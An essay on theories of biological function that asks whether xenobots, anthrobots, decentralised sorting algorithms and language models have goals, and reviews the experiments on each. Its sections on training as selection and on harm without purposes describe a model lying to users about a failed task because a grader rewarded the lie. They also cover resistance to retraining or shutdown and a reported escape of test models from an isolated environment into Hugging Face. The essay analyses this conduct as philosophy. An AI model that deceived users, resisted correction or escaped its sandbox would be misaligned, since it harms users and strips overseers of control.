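Biologists often explain a trait by its effect. On the leading account, for example, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson (2024) points out in *Functions and Populations* that this is puzzling, because the stripes come first and an effect cannot explain its own cause. The selected-effects theory solves the puzzle by appealing to earlier zebras, whose stripes deterred flies and so helped them leave descendants. Today's zebras inherited those stripes.

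Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. This definition separates functions from side effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a heart both pumps and thumps, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so the thumping has no function. The definition also allows a trait to fail at its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping.

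Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a broader definition, which also covers learned behaviour, words and tools. Roughly, an item has a proper function F if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
2. Something that has F as its own proper function produced the item as its normal means of doing F.

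Millikan calls functions of the second sort "derived".

In a commentary published with Blackiston and colleagues, Sam Kriegman reports that xenobots can repair their structure after significant damage. On the selection view, closing wounds is a proper function of the cells' response because selection favoured cells that do it, but restoring a xenobot is not a proper function because no earlier xenobot survived by mending itself.

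Derived functions complicate this verdict. A chameleon may turn a colour that no chameleon has turned before, and the colour still has a purpose if its mechanism is for matching whatever background the animal is on. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, uses derived functions to answer the longstanding complaint that a theory based on ancestry cannot handle anything new. The xenobot's repair has a derived purpose if frog cells have a mechanism for restoring whatever body they are part of, but the recovery of the whole body is a by-product if the cells only seal gaps in skin. Researchers could look for evidence of either mechanism by cutting xenobots of unusual shapes, since sealing alone would close the wound without restoring the shape.

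On this view, whether a xenobot has a goal may also depend on its generation. Xenobots reproduce by piling up loose cells, so a second-generation xenobot exists because its parent did this. But its cells come from frog embryos, not from the parent, and it would probably pile up cells whatever its parent had been like, so it is doubtful that it *copied* the behaviour, as Millikan's first condition requires.

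### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that shows a drawback of tying purposes to the past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Yet he cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Davidson could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

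Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal history, while Millikan, who had described a similar double in 1984, was more concerned with the missing evolutionary history. On the selected-effects theory, Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping, and he wants nothing, even while he is making himself food.

Many people find this absurd. Fred Dretske, another philosopher who ties thought to history, replied with a story about his old car. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles an exact copy of it, except that the needle of the copy's "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might call it broken. Millikan replies that her theory is about what purposes are, whatever people are inclined to call them. People who know what "gold" means still mistake fool's gold for it.

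She also makes an empirical claim, which matters more for xenobots. In 1989 she wrote that complicated goal-directed things in the real world always have the right sort of history. If so, goal-directed behaviour is a reliable sign of purpose, although it is not what makes something purposive. A xenobot is a partial Swampman, since its cells have an evolutionary past but the body they form does not. Her claim holds for xenobots if the functions of the cells account for everything the body does, but it is false if the body as a whole pursues something that none of the cells' mechanisms is for.

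In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan adds that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except by the standards of an observer. On her view, if his brain makes good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. By the same reasoning, the anthrobots that never move are not defective.

A shared history also helps us generalize from one case to others, even if this view of purposes is wrong and Swampman does have desires. Millikan notes that a student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherited their genes from shared ancestors and selection removed most harmful changes. Language models also resemble one another because they were trained on much the same text by much the same methods, so findings about one are some guide to the next.

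### Purposes from self-maintenance

According to the organisational theory, Swampman's heart has a purpose from its first beat. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define functions as causal relations "subject to closure" in a self-maintaining system. Closure means the parts depend on one another in a loop. The heart moves the blood, the blood keeps the other organs alive, and those organs maintain the conditions the heart needs.

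The theory would be too broad if it attributed functions to every process that keeps itself going, such as a candle flame, which melts the wax that feeds it. Mossio and colleagues therefore also require differentiation, meaning that distinct parts make distinct contributions.

A xenobot plausibly qualifies. Kriegman reports that xenobots maintain their structure without human help, and when a damaged one closes up, it restores the body in which its cells survive. The repair then has a function even if this is the first xenobot that ever lived. But the self-maintenance is limited, because a xenobot normally lives on yolk stored in its cells and lasts only until the yolk runs out. Piling up loose cells is a harder case because it does nothing for the xenobot doing it. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the theory to traits that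 work across generations, such as those for reproduction, and the piling might count under that version.

Having functions does not make a xenobot an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four conditions that researchers often confuse:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the structures that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends to preserve or regain a state in which it can survive.
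- **Agency:** it anticipates, and so adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of possible futures.
- **Open-endedness:** it can rebuild its own ways of sensing and acting, and even the norms by which it survives.

They consider it too permissive to call something an agent merely because it returns to a preferred state, as a thermostat does. Their June 2026 paper treats xenobots as "stress tests" for the theory, not as decisive evidence. They have in mind an experiment that would disturb a xenobot in an unfamiliar way and test whether it can repair or rebuild the links between what it senses and what it does. Kriegman's commentary gives a reason to expect little from the xenobots built by 2022, which had no known mechanism connecting sensing to movement. These xenobots sometimes seemed to "decide" to turn round or examine an object, but this may have been only an appearance. A xenobot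 could therefore be goal-directed without being an agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also think that current AI systems lack the self-maintenance that the organisational theory requires. A model can be very good at a task without having to keep itself in existence, so success at the task does not matter to the model.

### Whether training counts as selection

A language model has no body to maintain, but training strengthened some of its tendencies over others. Suppose a model fails at a programming task and tells the user it succeeded, although its developers never intended it to deceive. On the selected-effects theory, whether the deception has a purpose depends on how the model acquired it and on whether training counts as selection.

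The case for counting training is strongest in reinforcement learning. If a fraction *p* of a population has a trait, and those with it leave *w* offspring on average, the fraction in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of offspring in the whole population. An idealised form of reinforcement learning changes the probability of each answer by the same formula, with *w* larger for answers that earn more reward. To take invented numbers, suppose that the model at first lies about 1% of its failures and admits the rest. The grader cannot spot the lies and rewards them enough to make *w* twice as large for a lie as for an admission. The odds of a lie then double with every round of training, and after seven rounds the model lies more often than not. The lies have spread because of their effect on the grader, much as stripes spread because of their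 effect on flies. Millikan's definition explicitly includes learned behaviour, so she could give these lies a proper function.

Pretraining fits the selected-effects theory less well because no rival models compete and die out. Even Garson's more liberal 2017 version of the theory requires a trait to have persisted better than some alternative within a population, and it is unclear what the population would be when there is only one set of weights.

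The deception could also be a by-product. Perhaps the model learned from human text how people cover up their failures, and no grader ever rewarded it for doing the same. Its lies would then have no purpose, like the thumping of the heart, even if they looked purposeful. They could acquire a purpose later if a grader began to reward them and they became more common because of it. Under Millikan's second condition, developers' intentions also count. If they built the assistant to help users, helping is its derived function and lying to users is a malfunction.

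Selection also occurs among whole AI systems, as companies develop some and abandon others. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this will make advanced AI selfish and power-seeking. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds became docile because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

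Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich think matters most for predicting the result. They treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, and AI development as far from the typical case because engineers borrow ideas from rival systems, make large changes at once and choose what to keep. They call such systems domesticated but warn that they may not be safe, since an army could breed AI for killing. They also agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" by starting to copy themselves without human control.

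Their argument counts against the claim that market competition must produce selfishness, but it does not show that people who control selection will get only the traits they want. They mention that breeders who knew nothing of genetics sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and they concede that AI developers may be returning to that kind of trial and error. They also object that an AI which hides its motives to avoid being weeded out must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain its selfishness. This objection does not apply to the lie about the programming task, because that lie needs only a grader who cannot spot it.

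On the organisational theory, the lie has no function even if training rewarded it. The weights do not wear out while the model is idle, and engineers maintain the computers. A popular model may bring in the money that pays for its servers, but the company is then the self-maintaining system, and the model serves the company's purposes. A model that lied to avoid retraining would come closer to maintaining itself, since its lies would help preserve the weights that produced them. An AI system that bought its own computing power would come closer still.

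| | A xenobot repairs its body | A model lies about a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Selected-effects theory | No purpose for the body as a whole, unless the cells' repair mechanism supplies one | A purpose if training is selection and rewarded the lie; none if the lie is a by-product |
| Organisational theory | A purpose, while the xenobot maintains itself | No purpose |

On the selected-effects theory, the xenobot's repair and the language model's lie are most alike if both are by-products, but then neither has a purpose. The organisational theory treats the two cases differently, so on that theory a xenobot's goals are no evidence that a language model has goals.

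### Whose aims the behaviour serves

Researchers who build synthetic life often hope it will show how living things come to act for themselves. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, argues that they may be seeing "a mere projection of human agency". On this view, synthetic and natural autonomy differ in more than degree because they need different kinds of explanation. Evolutionary history explains what an animal's behaviour is for, but synthetic organisms have no such history, and their behaviour serves the aims of a research programme.

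Popa applies this to the computer-designed xenobots of 2020. Their makers specified a "desired behaviour", such as moving or carrying an object, and hoped xenobots would later be used in medicine and environmental clean-up. A xenobot that carries an object without help is independent of its makers in one sense, but the goal is still theirs.

One objection is that the computer did select these bodies, keeping the ones that moved well. Popa replies that they survived because they met the programmer's criterion, not because of an effect of their own traits. This distinction is hard to maintain, since the criterion was movement, which is an effect of their traits. Another objection is that breeders select cows for milk, and nobody denies that a cow's traits have biological functions. Popa answers that human intentions have altered or borrowed those functions. But the cow still has functions,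 so human involvement in selection cannot be enough to remove them.

Popa allows that the picture could change if synthetic organisms performed tasks quite different from the ones their makers designed them for. Basal xenobots come close to this, because nobody designed them for any task. But researchers can still project their own aims onto the results when they describe them. When anthrobots close a gap in nerve cells, for example, researchers who call this "repair" assume that the gap should be closed.

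Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) also centers on this kind of projection. The essay distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and belong to a self with an impulse to survive, while digital systems have narrow, programmed targets and no notion of self. Boudry argues that deception needs a "locus of interest", something that stands to gain. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but the genes behind the markings spread if the deception works. A language model's future does not depend in this way on whether it fools a user, so its deception is only apparent, like a chatbot's declaration of love.

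This is a reasonable account of why a model can lie without serving its own interests. But Boudry goes too far in claiming that AI systems want nothing beyond "what has been programmed into them". Trained systems also have dispositions that are neither evolved drives nor programmed targets, such as ChatGPT's liking for goblins, and developers find these the hardest to predict.

### Harm without purposes

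The main reply to both theories is that a system can do harm by reliably steering towards some state, whether or not that state counts as its goal. Boudry partly agrees, writing that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough". In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay cited this as a case of functional self-preservation. That interpretation is disputable, but the break-in did harm whichever theory of function is correct.

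Some of the disagreement may be about what "goal" means. Millikan retells William James's story of a camper who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him. He has gone round the squirrel if "round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. The two usually go together, so nobody had needed to choose between them. In animals, selection, self-maintenance and steering usually go together too, but a language model can have some of them without the others.

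In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) suggests asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar approach in their book on AI and human extinction. According to Fortnow (2025) in *Computers Don't Want*, they grant that AI has no desires of its own but hold that we can reason about it as though it did. Fortnow questions whether we should reason about AI this way.

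Whether such reasoning predicts well does not depend on how we define a goal. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argued that AI systems showed little sign of wanting for the same reason that they were poor at long projects. To complete a long project, a system has to keep working towards the result when something goes wrong, and that is wanting in the behavioural sense. One reply is that a system able to work out how to maximise X could also work out how to maximise Y, so it might want neither.

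Boudry debated the same issue with a reader who compared AI to a child punished for taking cookies. The child learns to avoid punishment but still likes cookies, and takes them again once no one is watching. Boudry answered that the child's liking for cookies comes from evolution, whereas an AI has no preferences among states of the world unless someone programs them or selection breeds them. The reader replied that reinforcement learning does breed them, because wanting a result is a very effective way to score well on complex tasks. This reply meets Boudry's condition but does not show that the preferences must be broad or lasting.

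The theories of function are more useful for questioning a further inference, that a system which steers towards a result also has a drive to survive. In animals, the two go together because natural selection produced both. Many AI safety researchers expect them to go together in AI because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. As Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is a proven source of selfishness. This objection is a reason not to assume that an AI system will value survival for its own sake. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a system would resist being switched off only until it has finished a task, because that requires only steering towards the result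 and recognising that a shutdown would prevent it.

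## Do the organisms show new abilities or reused ones?

Biologists can ask where a xenobot's abilities come from whether or not it has goals. Most of the argument concerns four behaviours. Xenobots swim, gather loose cells into new xenobots and respond to sound, and anthrobots help close a gap in a layer of nerve cells. Familiar abilities of frog and human cells explain the swimming well and the gathering fairly well. Nobody has found the mechanism behind the other two, so they are better candidates for new abilities.

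### Swimming

When xenobots became famous, some developmental biologists objected that they were just animal caps under a new name. Animal caps are the patches of embryo that become basal xenobots. The critics wrote mostly on social media. Douglas Blackiston, one of the people they were criticising, reports their objection in the 2023 commentaries he wrote with colleagues, and the critics themselves might have put it more sharply.

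Blackiston accepts much of it. He compares the cilia and muscle in the constructs to "windup toys" and thinks an unmodified animal cap should keep its old name. In his view, the advance was in engineering, because the team built with known tissues and changed how the constructs moved by choosing where to place muscle or cilia. He rejects press reports that the cells spontaneously produce new behaviours, and he has taken his name off several articles that he thought misrepresented the findings. He and Levin agree about what the tissue does but disagree about how much can be learned from it.

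Sam Kriegman notes that early tadpoles also glide on their cilia, at the same speed as the isolated tissue, so the xenobot's swimming is an ability of the embryo that the tissue keeps on its own. However, according to Pai and colleagues, cells with cilia are more than twice as dense on xenobots as on embryos of the same age, for reasons that are still unclear.

Anthrobots differ more from their source tissue, since the airway lining stays in place and its cilia move mucus. But Gumuskaya and colleagues list three other recent methods for growing balls of airway cells with cilia on the outside. The laboratories that developed these methods use the balls as models of lung tissue.

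Levin asks why anthrobots have exactly four types of movement, and part of the answer is how the researchers measured it. They filmed about 200 moving anthrobots for five hours, cut the paths into 30-second pieces and scored each piece for how straight it was and how steadily it turned. A clustering program then found four groups: straight paths, circles, curves that scored high on both measures, and irregular paths that scored low on both. Two measures that can each be high or low allow exactly four combinations. The groups still reflect something real, because an anthrobot that was circling in one period was still circling in the next 92% of the time. Irregular movement continued into the next period only 40% of the time, and the researchers regard this type as a transition between the others.

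The position of the cilia may explain much of how anthrobots move. Small, round anthrobots with an even coat of cilia did not travel, presumably because the cilia's pushes in different directions cancelled out. About 85% of those that swam in straight lines had larger, irregular bodies with cilia all over, while 88% of those that circled had cilia concentrated on part of the surface. These figures come from only about 30 travelling anthrobots, and the researchers have not shown that the arrangement causes the movement. They also don't know what makes one anthrobot develop differently from the next.

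### Gathering loose cells

Xenobots had already swept small particles into heaps as a side effect of moving around. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) replaced the particles with living cells. They put 12 round xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells from frog embryos and left them for 20 hours. The xenobots' movement pushed some of the cells into piles, and over about five days, piles of at least 50 cells could grow cilia and begin to swim. The researchers then moved the largest of these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where they served as the next parents.

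The process stopped after one generation in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth, which had the highest concentration of loose cells. The offspring became fewer and smaller until they could no longer swim. Without xenobots in the dish, the loose cells formed no offspring at any concentration tested. This control shows that something has to push the cells together, though it might not have to be alive.

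Three known abilities seem enough to explain the result. Cilia drive the xenobots around the dish, embryonic cells stick together when they touch, and a ball of these cells matures into skin with cilia. Cells also stick together and mature this way when an experimenter separates them and brings them back together.

The team's computer simulation supports this explanation. The program applied random forces to the surfaces of simulated xenobots and made loose cells stick on contact. The simulated bodies had no senses and no instruction to collect anything, but some of them built piles large enough to count as offspring. The team built in the assumption that such piles would mature into swimmers, as real frog cells were already known to do.

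The researchers also used the simulation to look for body shapes that would keep the process going longer. The best one they could build was a C, whose opening catches loose cells. In three trials, C-shaped xenobots produced two, three and four generations, and the shortest run ended early because of a fungal infection. Their offspring were round because loose frog cells form round balls whatever the parent's shape. Young xenobots therefore resemble round parents without inheriting their shape.

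The team describes the replication as spontaneous, whereas Blackiston calls it a fragile process that requires careful adjustment by the investigator. Both descriptions are fair, because no one selected or altered the cells to replicate this way, but they do so only in a dish that people stock with fresh cells. It is also unclear why tripling the concentration of loose cells did not make the offspring of round xenobots noticeably larger.

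### Responding to sound

Pai and colleagues tested xenobots with sound because they had unexpectedly found that the xenobots strongly expressed several genes known from the inner ear, including one whose loss causes deafness in humans and mice.

The researchers exposed seven mature xenobots, one at a time, to a 300 Hz vibration too weak to move the liquid visibly. They filmed each xenobot for ten minutes before, during and after the vibration. The xenobots circled at first. During the vibration, they moved in straighter lines or wide arcs and reached higher speeds, and afterwards they went back to circling.

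One control used nine one-day-old xenobots, which were about as large as the mature ones but had no cilia yet. They did not move at all, so the vibration was not just carrying the xenobots along. The other control used five embryos of the same age as the mature xenobots. They glided on their cilia and showed no significant change, which the team takes as evidence that vibration does not alter cilia in general.

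The embryo control is weaker than it looks. To stop the embryos from using their muscles, the researchers gave them tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks sensory-motor responses. An embryo that would normally react to the vibration might therefore not have reacted. Five embryos are also too few to rule out a small effect. Giving the xenobots tricaine as well would make the comparison fairer.

Even if only xenobots respond, the ability may be old. Coral larvae also swim with cilia and have no nervous system, yet they respond to the sounds of reefs, and nobody knows how they do it either. The inner-ear genes have presumably been under selection for a long time in animals that hear. If these genes are involved in the xenobots' response, their use in a ball of skin would be new. Blocking them and repeating the test would show whether they are involved.

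The response also does not show that a xenobot perceives sound and then changes course. Kriegman wrote in 2023 that xenobots' movements fit models of motors running blindly. Vibration might change how such motors run, for example by altering how the cilia beat on some parts of the surface.

### Closing a gap between nerve cells

The anthrobot experiment is perhaps the most surprising of the four, because airway cells do not normally meet nerve cells. Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a sheet of human nerve cells in a dish and scratched a strip of it bare. Single anthrobots can travel along such a scratch, but for the repair experiment the researchers crowded anthrobots together until they fused into larger clumps, then placed each clump across the scratch so that it touched both sides. The anthrobots therefore did not have to find the gap or position themselves over it.

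The team repeated this ten times. Five of the clumps stayed connected to both sides for three days, and nerve cells filled the gap under all five. Other parts of the scratch had far fewer nerve cells. The density under the clumps did not differ significantly from that of undamaged tissue. The team describes this as full recovery, but five cases are too few to rule out a moderate shortfall.

As a control, the researchers laid a piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, on scratched tissue for four days. The tissue did not repair, so the weight and touch of an inert object are not enough. But agarose differs from an anthrobot in many ways, and we can't tell from this control which difference matters. Repeating the experiment with a clump of ordinary airway cells would test whether any living tissue of this kind has the effect. Repeating it with liquid in which anthrobots had lived would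 test whether they release something that makes nerve cells grow.

A follow-up paper, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues, 2025), raises the possibility that molecules anthrobots release to heal themselves also help nearby tissue, which would be reuse of a wound response. Either way, the nerve cells grow fibres into the gap, which is something nerve cells already do. The anthrobots' swimming may be unrelated to this growth.

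### What the gene data can and cannot show

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, called transcripts, so counting transcripts shows which genes are active. In the 2025 anthrobot study, 8,992 of 22,518 transcripts differed between anthrobots and the human airway cells from which they grew. In a recorded talk, Levin mentions about 9,000 genes whose activity differs. The written version of the talk has "Xenobots" at this point, but the passage is about human airway cells, and the number matches the anthrobot study.

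The anthrobots in this comparison had just come out of the gel. Their cilia still faced inward and they could not yet swim, so swimming cannot have caused the 9,000 differences. Many of these differences probably arise whenever airway cells multiply into a ball and mature, as they do in the miniature airway tissues that other laboratories grow. Comparing anthrobots with those tissues would show which differences are unique to anthrobots.

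The researchers found further changes over the next ten days, as the cilia turned outward. They emphasise that anthrobots activate genes known from embryos, but two of these genes, *FOXA1* and *FOXA2*, also help control how the cells lining the lung multiply and mature.

One measurement did compare anthrobots with ordinary airway tissue. Chemical marks on DNA change with age, and by this measure, ten-day-old anthrobots made from a 21-year-old donor's cells had an age of about 19, while flat airway tissue grown from the same cells had an age of about 26. Growing as an anthrobot evidently affects this measure, but earlier work had found that growing cells in three dimensions can reduce signs of ageing.

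Pai and colleagues instead compared xenobots with whole embryos of the same age. Of 28,009 transcripts, 1,962 were much more common in the xenobots and 5,053 were much less common. Much of this difference comes from what each is made of. Xenobots consist entirely of the embryo's outer layer, which makes up about a tenth of an embryo, so they lack transcripts from muscle and gut.

The team therefore set the decreases aside. It then filtered the increases, removing genes known to be active in embryonic skin, duplicates, and genes it could not identify, which left 537. The list of skin genes came from younger embryos than those in the experiment, so some of the 537 may still be ordinary genes of older skin. The salt solution that xenobots live in is unlikely to have caused the increases. When the team raised embryos in it, only six transcripts changed significantly, although the embryos' intact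 skin may have protected them.

The remaining genes include some for cilia, stress, metabolism and detecting sound. Many are very old, with relatives across the animal kingdom. About 3.5% belong to a set of genes that cells switch on after an animal dies, compared with 1.6% of embryonic skin genes. Pai and colleagues write that the cells use the genome as a "resource book", which fits the reuse view well.

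The activity of most genes also varied more among xenobots than among embryos. The team suggests that the cells were trying out different patterns of gene activity until they found one that suited their new situation. It also mentions less striking explanations, including that embryos raised in groups tend to develop more uniformly.

Changed gene activity cannot by itself show that an ability is new. A frog's liver and skin use very different sets of genes, and both sets are products of the frog's evolution. All 537 genes were already in the frog genome, and the rules that switch them on may be inherited too, as they are when damaged cells activate stress genes. An active gene may also have no effect on behaviour.

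The data also don't show what caused the changes. Pai and colleagues conclude that the xenobots' new form and behaviour caused them, but the cells lost their neighbours, formed a ball and began to swim within a week, and any of these events could have altered gene expression. Keeping animal caps flat for the same week would help separate the effect of the new shape from the effect of leaving the embryo.

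### Selection inside a computer

Levin's inference depends on behaviours that nobody selected for, so we need to know what the computer selected for when it designed the xenobots of 2020. Kriegman and colleagues ran an evolutionary algorithm 100 times, each time from different random bodies. The program scored each body mainly by how far it travelled in ten seconds, and replaced poor performers with altered copies of better ones.

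The researchers built one of the winning designs with its cilia suppressed, so that only the heart muscle could move it. Six xenobots of this design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. The xenobots travelled much less when the researchers turned them upside down, which shows that the selected shape mattered.

The 2020 xenobots also gathered debris in their dishes, although the program had selected them for distance travelled and not for gathering. The same body can therefore show one behaviour it was selected for and another it was not.

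| Construct | What moves it | Origin of its shape | Behaviour selected in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 xenobots | Heart muscle | Computer design, then surgery | Travelling far |
| Basal xenobots | Cilia | Forms without shaping | None |
| C-shaped xenobots | Cilia | Computer design, then surgery | Producing more generations |
| Anthrobots | Cilia | Forms without shaping | None |

The gathering of cells by round xenobots is therefore better evidence about unselected behaviour than the longer runs by C-shaped ones. Researchers have also added abilities to some xenobots directly. *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) describes using a light-sensitive protein to create a molecular memory of exposure to a particular wavelength of light.

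### Unselected bodies and unselected abilities

Basal xenobots and anthrobots show that a body can form, move and affect its surroundings even though selection never acted on a body like it. To show that some of its cells' abilities are also unselected, researchers would have to find the mechanism behind a behaviour and show that it doesn't do the same job in a frog or a human airway, and that it doesn't follow from mechanisms that do.

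Researchers have nearly answered this question for self-repair. In the 2025 study, Gumuskaya and colleagues damaged 23 anthrobots with a needle. Sixteen returned to their original round shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover. Nearly all the recovery happened within 20 minutes. Anthrobots that the needle cut in two stayed in two pieces. The researchers think the repair probably comes from the general behaviour of epithelium, the type of tissue that lines airways and covers skin. Balls made from the skin cells of newborns recover in a similar way.

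If that is right, self-repair is an old ability of the tissue in a new body. The response to sound and the closing of the gap may also be old abilities, but until someone finds their mechanisms, they are not evidence of unselected abilities in the cells.

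## Can a fully known program do more than its instructions?

Sorting algorithms are programs that put a list of numbers in order. Levin chose them because they leave no room for an undiscovered mechanism. Each is about six lines long and deterministic, and computer science students have studied them for decades. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) reported two behaviours that no line of the code specifies. Numbers following the same algorithm tended to gather together, and lists sometimes became less orderly on the way to being sorted, which the team calls "delayed gratification".

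Levin treats these as small examples of motives that nobody built in, which he suspects language models also have. The clustering is real but seems to have an ordinary cause. The delayed gratification depends largely on how one measures order.

### Two changes to ordinary sorting

The study used three well-known sorting algorithms. Bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if the larger is on the left. Insertion sort builds a sorted section at the left end and moves each new number left into its place in that section. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position from the left.

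In a textbook, a single controller sees the whole list and carries out these steps. Zhang and colleagues removed the controller and gave each number its own copy of the rules:

- A bubble number compares itself with both neighbours and swaps with either if the two are out of order.
- An insertion number swaps only with its left neighbour, and only once everything to its left is in order.
- A selection number has a target place, at first the far left. It swaps with the number there if that number is larger, and otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

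Lists of 100 numbers still sorted themselves this way. The change also allowed a new experiment in which some numbers in a list follow one algorithm and the rest follow another. The code gives a number no information about which algorithm its neighbours follow, or even which one it follows itself.

The other change was to restrict how some numbers could move. Ordinary sorting assumes that every swap the program orders will happen, but in these runs swaps involving up to three of the numbers could fail. Some of these numbers could not start a swap, though their neighbours could still swap with them, and others could not move at all. The team added no step to check whether a swap had worked.

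Both changes make the program more like an embryo, which arranges its organs in order from head to tail without a central controller, even when some cells are damaged.

### Numbers that gather with their own kind

To measure clustering, the team calculated how often a number's neighbour followed the same algorithm. In a list split at random between two algorithms, this share started at about 0.5 and rose during sorting. It then returned to about 0.5, because the final order depends only on the numbers' values, which have nothing to do with their algorithms.

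As a control, the team tested lists in which the two labels stood for the same algorithm. It also tested lists containing ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. The highest shares, each based on 100 runs, were as follows.

| Mix | Two different algorithms | Same algorithm under two labels | Different algorithms, repeated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
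| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The controls peaked above 0.5 even though their labels had no effect. This is expected from chance, because the highest point of a fluctuating quantity lies above its average. The control peaks are therefore a fairer comparison than 0.5, which Levin usually uses when he describes the result. Measured against them, the excess is 4 to 12 percentage points, which is statistically significant but much smaller than a rise from 0.5 to 0.72 suggests.

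Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to the algorithms' different speeds. A list of only selection numbers needed about 1,100 swaps, while all-bubble and all-insertion lists each needed nearly 2,500. In a mixed list, the faster numbers reach their places first and so end up near one another, until the slower ones catch up and split the groups. Similarly, when fast and slow runners start a race in random order, the fast ones soon end up together, although nobody has chosen whom to run beside.

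If this explanation is right, bubble and insertion numbers should cluster least, because they are about equally fast. They did, with an excess of only 4 points. Lists with repeated numbers provided a further test, because a 5 can sit anywhere among the other 5s, so sorting does not have to break up the groups. The clustering lasted to the end of the run in both mixes that included selection sort, but peaked 13% of the way through in the mix of bubble and insertion sort. The small excess in that mix may have a related cause, which is that bubble numbers begin to move at once while most insertion numbers have to wait.

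Levin has said that the runs with repeated numbers show how much the numbers would cluster if sorting did not pull them apart. In *Discussion with David Spivak 1*, on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he told Spivak, a mathematician, that in these runs they "clump way more". The published peaks in clustering don't support this. The clusters lasted longer with repeated numbers, but two of the three peaks were slightly lower than without them.

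The team also predicts from the clustering that if a flatworm contained stem cells from two species, its body would become a patchwork, each patch with the character of one species. The sorting runs support lasting patches only if many places in the body are interchangeable, as the places among the 5s are. When every number was different, the clusters had disappeared by the end.

### Does the list take a detour?

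The idea of delayed gratification comes from the psychologist William James. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and never move apart to go around it, whereas a person will walk away from a goal to get past a wall. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same ability in sorting. They count an error wherever a number is smaller than the one before it, and look for moves that temporarily add errors but lead to gains later. Their index divides the increase in order after each dip in order by the size of the dip.

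For bubble sort, the average index was 0.24 with no stuck numbers, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, the average rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort had the highest scores of the three but showed no clear trend as more numbers got stuck.

A dip can occur even without an obstacle, as when bubble sort is run on the list 2 4 1 3. The 4 and the 1 are neighbours in the wrong order, so bubble sort swaps them, giving 2 1 4 3. Two more swaps sort the list.

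| List | Neighbouring pairs out of order | All pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap increases the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, but it reduces the total number of wrong pairs, neighbouring or not. The list starts with three wrong pairs (2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3), and the swap corrects 4 and 1.

Swapping two out-of-order neighbours reduces the number of out-of-order pairs in the list by exactly one. If the neighbours are *a* and *b*, any other number *c* is either to the left of both or to the right of both, and it stays on that side after the swap. The only pair whose order changes is *a* and *b*, which goes from wrong to right.

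Bubble and insertion numbers make no other kind of move. A stuck number can prevent a swap, but it can't cause two numbers that are already in order to swap. So neither algorithm ever makes the list less sorted, measured over all pairs, however many numbers are stuck.

A claim that a system moves away from its goal needs a measure of how far away the goal is, so the choice between the two counts matters. When every number can move, the count of all out-of-order pairs equals the number of neighbour swaps still needed to sort the list. Swapping the 4 and the 1 in 2 4 1 3 gives 2 1 4 3, which reduces the swaps still needed from three to two, even though the change looks like a retreat by the other count.

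### What stuck numbers add

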